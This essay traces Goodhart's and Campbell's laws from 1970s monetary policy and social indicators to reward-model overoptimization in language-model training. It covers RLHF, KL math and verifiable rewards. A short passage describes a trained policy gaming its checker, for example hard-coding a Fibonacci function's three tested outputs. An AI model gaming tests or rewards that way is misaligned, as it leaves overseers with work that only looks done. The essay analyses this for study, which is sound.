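# Goodhart's and Campbell's Laws as Predictors of Proxy Overoptimization in Machine Learning

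## Proxies, goals and how a language model is trained against a reward

A company that runs a telephone helpline wants to solve its callers' problems. It cannot easily observe whether it does, since many callers find out only days later if the advice worked, so the managers count the calls each employee closes in an hour. This count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true goal of solving problems. As long as nothing depends on the count, it probably gives some indication of how many problems an employee solves, because employees who know the product tend to finish sooner. Once the managers pay a bonus for a high count, an employee can earn it by learning the product, but also by cutting callers off or passing hard cases to a colleague.

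In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart and the evaluation researcher Donald Campbell separately warned that an indicator loses its value when officials use it to steer people. A similar problem later arose in machine learning. Engineers often cannot write down what they want from a system, so they train it to score well on a proxy they can compute, and the system can reach a high score without doing what they wanted. Did Goodhart's and Campbell's warnings predict what happened when machines optimized proxies?

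It isn't obvious that Goodhart's and Campbell's laws apply to machine learning, because the mechanisms look different. The helpline employee knows what the count is for and decides to get round it, whereas a training algorithm adjusts numbers inside a program in whatever direction raises a score, and the program doesn't need to understand the score. The laws could hold for machines for reasons Goodhart and Campbell never considered, or hold only in part. This depends largely on how the training works, and most of the recent evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots.

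### From human comparisons to a reward model

A language model continues a piece of text, the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one, so it also assigns a probability to every complete answer. In this sense the model is a policy, a rule for choosing outputs. Developers first train it to imitate by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, and then in example answers that people have written for the purpose. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this objective fails to distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice among synonyms.

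Developers would like to optimize the answer to a question such as "How helpful is this response?", an example from OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. A person has to check each response carefully to answer that, and training requires far more responses than people can check. For summaries, researchers had long used ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a human. Stiennon and colleagues considered ROUGE a rough proxy for quality and replaced it with a neural network that predicts which summary people would prefer. The procedure built around such a network is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

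Training against a learned reward starts with people comparing texts. Stiennon and colleagues showed paid labelers a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and the labelers picked the better one; the published dataset holds 64,832 such choices. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had labelers pick the best of four options, so the time spent reading each prompt covered more options. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

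The developers then fit a reward model to the choices. They take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two such scores into a prediction about the labeler:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A leads by one point and 88 percent if A leads by two. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's actual choice. When one answer leads by two points, the penalty is about 0.13 if the labeler chose that answer and about 2.13 if the labeler rejected it. Lowering the average penalty over many thousands of pairs moves the scores towards the labelers' preferences. Only differences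 between scores matter, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of a course on these methods. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and developers fix the zero point by convention.

The finished reward model is an imperfect proxy for the true goal. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged several gaps. Their roughly 40 contractors had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess from the text alone what each customer wanted. Two labelers agreed on a comparison only about 73 percent of the time. The team also told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because it cared most about those two. The reward model therefore learned from judgements based on different priorities from those used to evaluate the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*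 (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes the mismatch between the reward model and the labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. A better reward model narrows only the mismatch with the labels.

### Optimizing the policy against the reward

In each round of reinforcement learning, the algorithm draws a prompt, the policy writes an answer, and the reward model gives the whole answer a single score. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Stiennon and Ouyang and their colleagues used, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with better-than-expected scores more probable, and the next round starts from the updated policy. No person reads the answers during this stage, which Ouyang and colleagues ran on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Developers can stop to collect new comparisons on the updated policy's answers and refit the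 reward model, but until they do, the policy keeps changing against a fixed proxy.

Best-of-n sampling is much simpler than reinforcement learning. The developer draws n answers to the same prompt from an unchanged policy, scores them with the reward model and shows the user the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, whereas in reinforcement learning their size matters too. The method takes more computation because the policy must generate n answers for each one the user sees. Researchers who study proxies like it because they can calculate exactly how strongly it selects for high scores.

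Optimization strength is how hard a process selects or trains for a high proxy value. For best-of-n, the obvious measure is n, and for reinforcement learning one could count training steps, but 500 steps can't be compared directly with n = 500. Researchers therefore often measure how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting one.

### KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is usually used to measure how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting policy. An answer's log ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the answers that the optimized policy produces. It is measured in nats and is zero if the two policies are identical.

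Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a case small enough to work by hand. A model has two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, and the reward is higher for the good one. With n = 2, the bad answer survives only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. The good answer's probability has gone from 1/2 to 3/4 and the bad answer's from 1/2 to 1/4, so

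KL = 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 ≈ 0.13 nats.

Real models have astronomically many possible answers, and there a general formula is more convenient:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

OpenAI explains the leading term intuitively. Keeping the best of n is roughly like sampling only from the top 1/n of the distribution, and a policy restricted to a region that had probability 1/n has moved by exactly ln n. The correction, which is never more than one nat, appears because the best of n draws sometimes falls outside the top 1/n. The exact expression comes from ranking all answers by reward on a scale u from 0 to 1, where a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n draws lands below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula.

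The KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the original model's is about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. It grows logarithmically, so once n is large, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. This makes best-of-n impractical for applying a lot of optimization, a built-in limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In the two-answer example, the formula gives 0.19 nats, while the true value is 0.13. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true value never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The gap arises because the model can repeat an answer, and a repeat adds no new option to choose from. The formula is close when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n draws, as is normal for long text, but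 it can be far from the true value for one-word answers.

KL divergence works well as a scale for a single method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or the true goal, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add few nats. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n can therefore put different amounts of pressure on the proxy even when both move the policy by ten nats.

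Developers also use the divergence as a leash. In the set-up of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward that the policy receives for an answer is

r − β × ln(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy)

where β is a number the developers choose. If the policy has become ten times as likely to give an answer, it loses 2.3β from that answer's reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. The ideal policy under such a penalty has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. With β = 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by 2.7; with β = 0.1, by about 22,000. A small β therefore means strong optimization, and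 any error in r goes into the same exponent as the part of r that is right.

### Programs that check answers

When a task has a checkable answer, a program can supply the reward instead of a learned model. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has become central to training reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models still go through a lot of training on human preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples of verifiable rewards. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and the checker extracts its final answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model writes a function to compute the nth Fibonacci number, and the checker runs the code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and returns 1 if the outputs are 0, 1 and 55.

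Some writers think training with verifiable rewards solves the problem of imperfect proxies. The lecture notes *RL from Verifiable Rewards* state that such training "eliminates the proxy problem entirely", and Lambert explains that most developers don't use a reward model in these domains because models there are robust to over-optimization. This view is partly right, because the reward doesn't depend on a learned prediction of human taste, and a wrong sum earns no reward for sounding confident.

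The Fibonacci checker tests only three inputs, but the developer wants a function that works on all of them. A function that merely looks up the three expected outputs earns full reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes the reward the designer intends from the reward the checker emits. A false negative occurs when the checker rejects a correct answer. For example, a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2". A false positive occurs when the checker accepts an incorrect answer. Which answers count as incorrect depends on the goal. If the developer wants valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Formal mathematics narrows the gap between the two rewards but does not close it. The proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but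 someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Gupta and Joshi also distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors give the policy nothing to learn, but a checker that errs whenever an answer has some recognizable feature, such as a keyword or a format, rewards that feature. A policy that produces the feature often enough will learn to produce it more. The lecture notes' claim therefore seems too strong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the verifier in mathematics and code as exact, which is fair when the goal is a matching final answer and the comparison is sound. Outside those conditions, it is safer to say, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does, that verifiable rewards are "only as reliable as their verifiers".

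### Overfitting and overoptimization

Overoptimization is easily confused with overfitting, an older and more familiar failure in machine learning. A model overfits when it picks up peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Its accuracy rises on the training data but falls on data held out from training. Lambert stresses that both figures measure the same task on different data. Overoptimization means pushing a proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving or starts to fall, and it can happen even with no gap between old and new data.

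Suppose a reward model scores long answers too highly. If the policy scores well under this model on its training prompts but poorly on new ones, it has overfitted, and training on more prompts should help. If it scores well on the new prompts too, but readers find its answers padded, it has learned what the developers rewarded. More prompts will not fix the padding, and a held-out test that uses the same reward model will not detect it.

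Gao and colleagues observe that overfitting can be treated as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal includes performance on everything outside it. Overfitting can also occur one stage earlier, in the reward model. Lambert calls this estimation error and lists it among the sources of error in the whole procedure, alongside approximation error, where the reward model cannot represent people's preferences however much data it gets. If a reward model overfits its comparisons, the policy is trained against a proxy that contains errors, and testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model does not remove them.

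## 1956–1997: How Goodhart's and Campbell's laws came to be stated

Goodhart's law grew out of an equation that fitted past data well and then failed on new data. The main cause seems to have been a change in the banking system between the two periods, although the failure looks like overfitting. The equation described the demand for money, meaning how much money households and companies choose to hold given their incomes, the price level and the interest they could earn elsewhere. If that demand is predictable, a central bank can learn something about spending and future inflation from the growth of the money stock, and can try to steer that growth with interest rates. The money stock was a proxy for the true goal of low inflation.

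### The money-demand equations

By 1970 economists at the Bank of England believed they had found a predictable relationship. Charles Goodhart, who had joined the Bank in 1968, and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated it in *The importance of money* (1970). It looked stable for both narrow money (M1), which consists of cash and current accounts, and broad money (M3), which also includes deposits that pay interest. Goodhart and Crockett noted that the assets people use as money could change if it became profitable to use others.

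Graham Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), tested whether the relationship had lasted. Hacche fitted equations to quarterly data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. In outline, each equation had the form

ln M = b₀ + b₁ ln Y + b₂ ln P + b₃ ln(1 + r) + γ ln M₋₁

where M is the money people hold, Y real income, P the price level, r an interest rate on competing assets and M₋₁ the money people held one quarter earlier. The last term allows for slow adjustment. Hacche assumed that people have a desired holding and close a fixed share, 1 − γ, of the gap each quarter. For M3, γ was 0.64, so people closed 36 percent of the gap in one quarter and about 83 percent in a year.

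An equation's standard error is the typical size of its misses on the data used to fit it, and for M3 it was just under 1 percent. If the equation still held, the true figure should have fallen within two standard errors of the forecast about 95 percent of the time, so ten quarters would probably include one larger miss or none. The M3 equation had eight, and its forecasts were too low in nine of the ten quarters. The M1 equation had two large misses, which could happen by chance about 9 percent of the time if the quarters were independent. The test was fairly lenient, because Hacche used the true money stock for the previous quarter in each forecast, so errors could not build up.

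Hacche blamed a 1971 reform called Competition and Credit Control. Until then the large high-street banks had fixed their deposit rates by agreement, and the authorities had capped bank lending. The reform ended both, and the banks began to bid for large deposits. They also began to issue certificates of deposit, tradable receipts for large sums left with a bank. Private holders outside the banks held about £420 million in sterling certificates in September 1971 and £1,470 million by the end of 1972. M3 had become a better investment, but an equation fitted to years when the main banks hardly competed on interest could not account for the change.

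Several facts fit this explanation. M1, which contains no deposits of this kind, grew by about 20 percent between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, while M3 grew by about 75 percent and companies' holdings of M3 roughly doubled. Canada had freed its banks in a similar way in 1967, and its money stock had then behaved much like Britain's. At times in 1972 and 1973, the rates on large deposits rose above what the best customers paid for an overdraft, so a company could borrow from a bank, deposit the money and keep the difference. This raised M3 without anyone spending more. When Hacche added the certificate rate to the M3 equation and refitted it on data up to the end of 1972, the forecast missed significantly in only one of the next five quarters, this time because it was too high.

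Another possibility is that the relationship had never been firm. In Hacche's original M3 equation, the estimated effect of income was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Hacche also compared the estimates with two earlier sets from the Bank and found disagreements that changes in the data did not explain. If the relationship was partly an accident of the 1960s, some of it would have disappeared whatever the banks did.

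### How far the evidence concerns control

Goodhart's law is about regularities that officials use for control, but a public target cannot have broken the equation, because Britain began publishing monetary targets only in 1976 (Hotson 2010, *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*). The target for M3 came in July of that year, more than two years after Hacche's last data point. Even then, a minister told Parliament that the 12 percent figure was an outcome consistent with the government's aims "rather than a rigid target" (Hansard 1976).

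There was also a secret target, which *The 1981 Budget*, a history of British monetary policy in these years, traces to March 1972, when the finance minister agreed to aim for M3 growth of about 20 percent over the coming financial year. The figure came directly from the Bank's demand-for-money equations, so on paper officials were using the regularity for control. In practice they put little pressure on it, because the prime minister, Edward Heath, resisted the higher interest rates that control would have needed. M3 grew by 27 percent. Hacche's M3 equation had also missed significantly in the last quarter of 1971 and the first of 1972, before the target could have had much effect.

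The reform itself gives a better reason to connect the failure with control. In the memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalled that the Bank used his estimates to argue for abolishing the limits on lending. If the demand for money was stable and responded to interest rates, officials could manage it with interest rates alone. Officials therefore changed the rules partly because they relied on a regularity, and the new rules changed the behaviour that had produced it. That is a kind of control, but it is quite different from putting pressure on a target. Nobody set out to distort M3 either, since the banks wanted deposits and their customers wanted interest.

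Some economists at the Bank had seen the danger. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, revisits three internal papers from autumn 1969, one of them his own. Their common theme was that if the lending limits and the agreement on deposit rates were abolished together, the authorities would need to keep some power to stop banks from bidding for funds, or interest rates could spiral. The economists had therefore anticipated much of the trouble by ordinary reasoning about what banks would do under new rules, without a general law about statistics.

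A later episode is closer to what the law describes, because the authorities applied pressure deliberately and the banks learned how to escape it. In December 1973 the Bank introduced the "corset", a set of penalties for banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Goodhart thought it worked rather well at first, and M3 growth slowed quickly. When the authorities brought the corset back in 1976, the banks were better prepared to move business into channels that the controlled figures did not cover.

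### Goodhart's remark and the Lucas critique

In a 1975 paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once officials put pressure on it "for control purposes". He later reprinted the paper as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In his memoir, he called the remark a "jocular footnote". In *Goodhart's law* (2025), his entry in the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*, he described it as a throwaway line based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis.

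Goodhart also drew on evidence from outside Britain. In the early 1970s, money-demand equations failed in most developed countries, and according to Goodhart, the equation for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen to follow almost always failed worst. The oil shock, the property boom and the sharp swings in interest rates could explain why the equations failed in general, but not obviously why the one for the chosen measure did worst.

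Selection may explain part of the pattern. Goodhart says in the encyclopedia entry that countries tended to choose the measure that had been most stable until then. Choosing the best of several past records partly selects for luck, so the chosen measure should become somewhat less stable even if nobody uses it for anything. But this effect should only bring the measure back towards the others, not make it worse than them, so selection cannot explain the whole pattern Goodhart remembered. Britain also doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Goodhart wrote that both M1 and M3 had looked stable, and that the Bank preferred M3 largely because officials could break its growth down into sources such as bank lending. Neither recollection goes through the countries one by one, so the pattern is best treated as a well-placed observer's impression.

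In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas published a more developed argument, now known as the Lucas critique. According to the summary in Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), policymakers who find a relationship between two economic variables cannot count on it to persist once they adopt a policy meant to exploit it. The usual example is inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by raising inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that the extra jobs would disappear once workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices. Lucas acknowledged that his main point was not entirely new.

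Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, gives a more everyday example. Suppose that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would find that couples married without rings, or had children without marrying. The link fails because rings do not cause births, and because it depended on customs that held while the data were gathered. It fails even though no one falsifies a figure or chases a reward.

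Steele considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique because Lucas offered a way to forecast the effects of a new policy. An economist can model how people make decisions and work out how they would respond to the policy. Goodhart's law includes no such method. In his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart accepted that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, that people change their behaviour when the method of control changes. He considered his law somewhat more general because it also covers the authorities. Officials who have announced a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation of the result when they notice it.

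Hacche's findings fit Lucas's argument more closely than Goodhart's sentence. The equation was estimated on data from years with one set of banking rules and failed under another, and a change of rules is enough for Lucas's argument to apply. If pressure were the cause, the relationship should have weakened as officials used it to set policy, but British officials had barely begun to do so.

### Campbell's two laws

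Donald Campbell, a social psychologist, came to the problem through evaluation research, a field he helped to build that studies whether social programs achieve what their designers intend. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he observed that some official statistics, such as the unemployment rate and the cost-of-living index, had become part of political decisions in much the way that votes are. From this he drew two "pessimistic laws", which he thought held at least in the United States. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

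These are separate kinds of damage. On the telephone helpline, an employee who logs calls that never took place corrupts the count without harming any caller, while one who cuts callers off makes the service worse but leaves the count of closed calls accurate. An auditor who checks the log against the telephone records would catch the invented calls but miss the damage to the service.

Campbell's opening example concerns only the indicator. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count, while the census had few safeguards, all easy to evade. Yet people suspected the vote counts and widely trusted the census, even though it missed many young Black men. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to corrupt the count. Until recently, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Of all his examples,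 this comes closest to a controlled comparison, since the two counts took place in the same city with very different stakes. But it relies on public reputation and gives no measured error for either count, and elections differ from censuses in many other ways.

The police example shows both kinds of damage. Campbell drew on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's 1966 account of how officers in some American police departments responded to pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a citizen's complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the crime, and nobody had an independent list of complaints to check against. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and each confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these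 confessions were false. Campbell added that the main effect of President Nixon's well-publicized crackdown on crime had been to corrupt the crime statistics, as police under-recorded offences or moved them into less serious categories.

A school experiment in Texarkana paid private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, based on how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test, and defended this by pointing out that their agreement defined the goal as a higher score on that test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence. Once the scores became the goal of teaching, the tests stopped being good indicators and the teaching suffered too.

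He also mentioned rumours of subtler tricks in other programs of this kind. Staff could give the first test in a way that kept scores low, to leave more room for improvement, or they could admit only the lowest scorers. Some children score low on a given day through bad luck, and on average they do better next time even if they have learned nothing, so a program that selects on a low first score will appear to work. Even an honest program that admitted the weakest pupils because they needed help most would show this false gain.

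Campbell took the Soviet Union's experience as a sign that the problem may be universal. Before Soviet planners set quantitative targets, the value, weight and number of goods a factory made had each been a useful summary of its productivity. When the target was monetary value, managers made a single product to avoid stopping to retool. A nail factory made its largest nails when the target was weight and its smallest when it was the number of items. The reported totals could be correct while the country had too many goods that nobody needed and too few that people did need. Changing the target only changed the distortion, which suggests that officials cannot fix the problem simply by finding a better single number.

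Peter Blau found a similar pattern in his studies of American government offices. When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick interviews that found few people suitable work. When it judged them by the number of people placed, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help.

Campbell's last case is the body count in the Vietnam War. Early American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and unbelievably high, so officials replaced them with a more cautious measure, the number of enemy bodies left on the battlefield. They then used this count to judge battalions, and having bodies to count became a military goal alongside or in place of holding territory. Senior officers passed the pressure down, and in a guerrilla war it was often unclear who counted as an enemy. Campbell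 connected this with the massacre at My Lai, where American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians, and wrote bitterly that Lieutenant William Calley was "merely engaged in getting bodies to count". That claim goes further than his evidence, since other units worked under the same pressure and committed no massacre. His point that the count became a goal is more convincing, and it is a warning to designers of indicators because the count was meant to be harder to inflate than the earlier estimates.

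Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously. The cases show that both kinds of damage occur, and often how, but not how common the damage is, because he picked examples in which something had gone wrong. This is a little surprising, since elsewhere in the paper he urged evaluators to assign people to programs at random so that they have a fair comparison. He also listed the cost-of-living index among the statistics that already shaped decisions, yet a few pages later he said it seemed "relatively immune to distortion". An indicator can therefore be used in decisions without being ruined, and Campbell wanted researchers to find out which institutional arrangements had protected this one.

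### Campbell's safeguards

Campbell's proposals mostly came from asking how people had uncovered the corruption in his own examples. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator had found that the contractors were teaching the test. In a later contracting study in Seattle, the teachers' union had acted as watchdog, and its interest in catching private competitors may partly explain why it was effective. Campbell wanted to design such roles into programs instead of leaving them to chance.

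Campbell also made two recommendations in the paper that bear on this problem. The first was that evaluators should collect the judgements of staff, clients and local observers as well as numbers. If the two disagree, evaluators should treat the numbers as suspect until they understand why. In the helpline example, a manager who saw complaints rise along with the count of closed calls would look into the count before paying the bonus. The second was that evaluators should judge policies and refuse to judge individual administrators or clients. He thought this morally right, but admitted that it was also prudent, since people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation and will try to. Refusing to judge individuals gives them less reason to manipulate the evaluation, and using an outside evaluator makes it easier to detect if they do.

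Many writers, including Campbell, assumed that several imperfect indicators would be safer than one. A nail factory with targets for both weight and number could no longer succeed by making only giant nails or only tiny ones. But Campbell noted that V. F. Ridgway, who had published a pessimistic essay on performance measures in 1956, doubted that this would help. Campbell left the disagreement unresolved. There is good reason for doubt, because employees have to guess which indicator matters most unless managers weight them in a formula, and a formula produces a single score that employees can work towards instead. Several indicators probably help most when a trick that raises one lowers another, and much less when one trick raises them all. Machine-learning researchers later built counterparts to several of these safeguards, including the use of many indicators at once.

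### Who came first, and the sentence people now quote

Goodhart's name is better known in machine learning, but Campbell seems to have had the idea first. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that Campbell's law arguably has precedence. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, more definitely describes two independent discoveries, first Campbell's and then Goodhart's. He follows Jeff Rodamar, who argued in 2018 that versions of Campbell's claim go back to 1969. Campbell's 1976 paper gives some support for that date, since it cites his 1969 article, *Reforms as Experiments*, for the view that multiple indicators would ease the problem. According to the record of the paper's later journal reprint, Campbell also presented a version of it at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, a year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney.

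In 1971, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz described how people can serve the formal measure of a task at the expense of its real purpose. The underlying observation is older. Ridgway made it in 1956, and the studies of Soviet factories that Campbell used date from 1954 and 1957. In the 1970s, Campbell and Goodhart each added a general statement short enough to quote.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote the sentence that most people now call Goodhart's law. It came out of a debate about accountability in British public institutions. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, in a chapter on the history of accountability, extended the law from monetary policy to measures and targets in general. Strathern followed him in 1997 with an article on the auditing of British universities, as McIntyre (2000) records, in which she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases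 to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, places the sentence on page 308 of her article.

Strathern's sentence is clearer than Goodhart's, but it makes a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote that a regularity tends to collapse under pressure, which can be light or heavy. In Strathern's version, a measure either is a target or isn't, and it stops being good once it is one. Goodhart made a similar change in 1997, when he quoted his law from memory and wrote that the regularity "will collapse", leaving out "tend to". Strathern's wording also leaves out the relationship between two quantities. In 1972, M3 became a worse guide to spending and inflation, but it did not become a bad measure of bank deposits.

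Some later writers extend the law further, to measurement itself. The FORRT entry defines it as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and McIntyre compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Campbell's example of the Chicago census is evidence against this. Officials had measured the population for decades without corrupting the figures much, and Campbell explained that little depended on them.

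### What later evidence can check

Together, the texts of the 1970s make five testable claims, only some of which appear in Goodhart's sentence. The claims about damage to the process and the value of independent checks come from Campbell, who also stated most clearly that damage grows with use.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Using an indicator for control weakens its link with the true goal. | The indicator predicts the goal just as well after officials attach rewards to it. |
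| More pressure does more damage. | Damage stays the same, or shrinks, as the stakes rise. |
| The activity suffers as well as the figures. | People distort the figures, but the underlying work is as good as before. |
| The cause is the way people respond to being controlled. | The same failure appears where nobody responds to the indicator. |
| Independent checks reduce the damage. | Indicators with outside auditors become as corrupt as those without. |

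Neither Goodhart nor Campbell said how much pressure is too much. Campbell's "the more ... the more" gives only the direction of the effect, so a manager can't tell from it whether a small bonus is safe or a large one disastrous. Nor did they say whether the true goal might improve at first. A modest reward for test scores might lead teachers to prepare better lessons, while only a larger one might make it worthwhile to coach students for particular questions. In that case, scores and learning would rise together for a while and then diverge. Campbell's text doesn't rule this out, although Strathern's sentence seems to. From 1979 onwards, economists studied both questions using formal models of incentives and data from schools and hospitals.

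Most of Campbell's cases involve people who understood the indicator and had something to gain from it. But a proxy may also fail without anyone gaming it, and such cases are closer precedents for a training algorithm. Banks and depositors changed what M3 meant while pursuing ordinary business, and when a school program admits the lowest scorers, their marks will rise even if the staff are honest.

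## 1979–2010: Tests of the warnings in economics, schools and hospitals

By 1979 economists such as Bengt Holmström had a mathematical theory of incentive pay, but it could not describe any of Campbell's cases because it contained no proxy. In this theory, an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries, so pay depends on output. Output depends partly on luck, so strong incentives expose the worker to risk, and the best contract balances motivation against insurance. "Output" stands for everything the employer cares about except the wage bill, and the contract rewards it directly. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admitted to "continuing embarrassment" that this model could not even express the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 management article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

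Sears repeated the folly when it paid its auto-repair mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into buying unnecessary repairs. Sears dropped the scheme in 1992, when California officials were preparing to close its repair business in the state. But Gibbons also cites a firm whose output rose after it began paying its windshield installers per windshield instead of by salary. Economists needed a theory to explain why this sort of pay works for windshields and fails for car repairs.

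### Rewarding one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) started from a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and drill the basic skills on the test instead. The opponents preferred a fixed salary.

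In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The teacher enjoys the work up to a point and so teaches some thinking skills without a bonus. If the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's energy, each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces some effort on thinking. The amount displaced is C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₁₂ is how much more tiring one kind of teaching becomes when the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly teaching thinking skills becomes tiring in its own right. The best bonus per point on the test is then

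α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking, C₁₁ is the equivalent of C₂₂ for basic skills, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the test's error. The denominator contains the old trade-off between motivation and insurance. The numerator is what Holmstrom and Milgrom added: the value of more basic-skills teaching, minus the value of whatever it displaces.

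Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 when spent on basic skills and 2 when spent on thinking, and each unit spent on basic skills displaces half a unit spent on thinking. The numerator is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the school should pay no bonus, however accurate the test. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be for basic skills alone. The dispute about teachers' pay is therefore partly a factual one, about whether drilling crowds out other learning or prepares pupils for it.

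Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result is that, in their model of a home renovation, a fixed fee is the best way to pay the builder, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but cannot write courtesy or attention to detail into a contract. They assume that the job is worthless if the builder takes no care, and that an hour is equally tiring however the builder spends it. On a fixed fee, the builder willingly works some number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. Even a small bonus for speed gives the builder a reason to spend every hour on speed and none on care.

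This is close to Strathern's sentence that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. But it holds only if the builder has no preference between careful and fast work. A builder who took some pride in careful work would give it up only for a larger bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cited fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90 percent of any extra sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives. Unlike an owner, a manager on commission could neglect the restaurant without losing part of its future value. The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because nobody had measured what managers would have neglected if paid on commission.

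### Baker's model of a distorted measure

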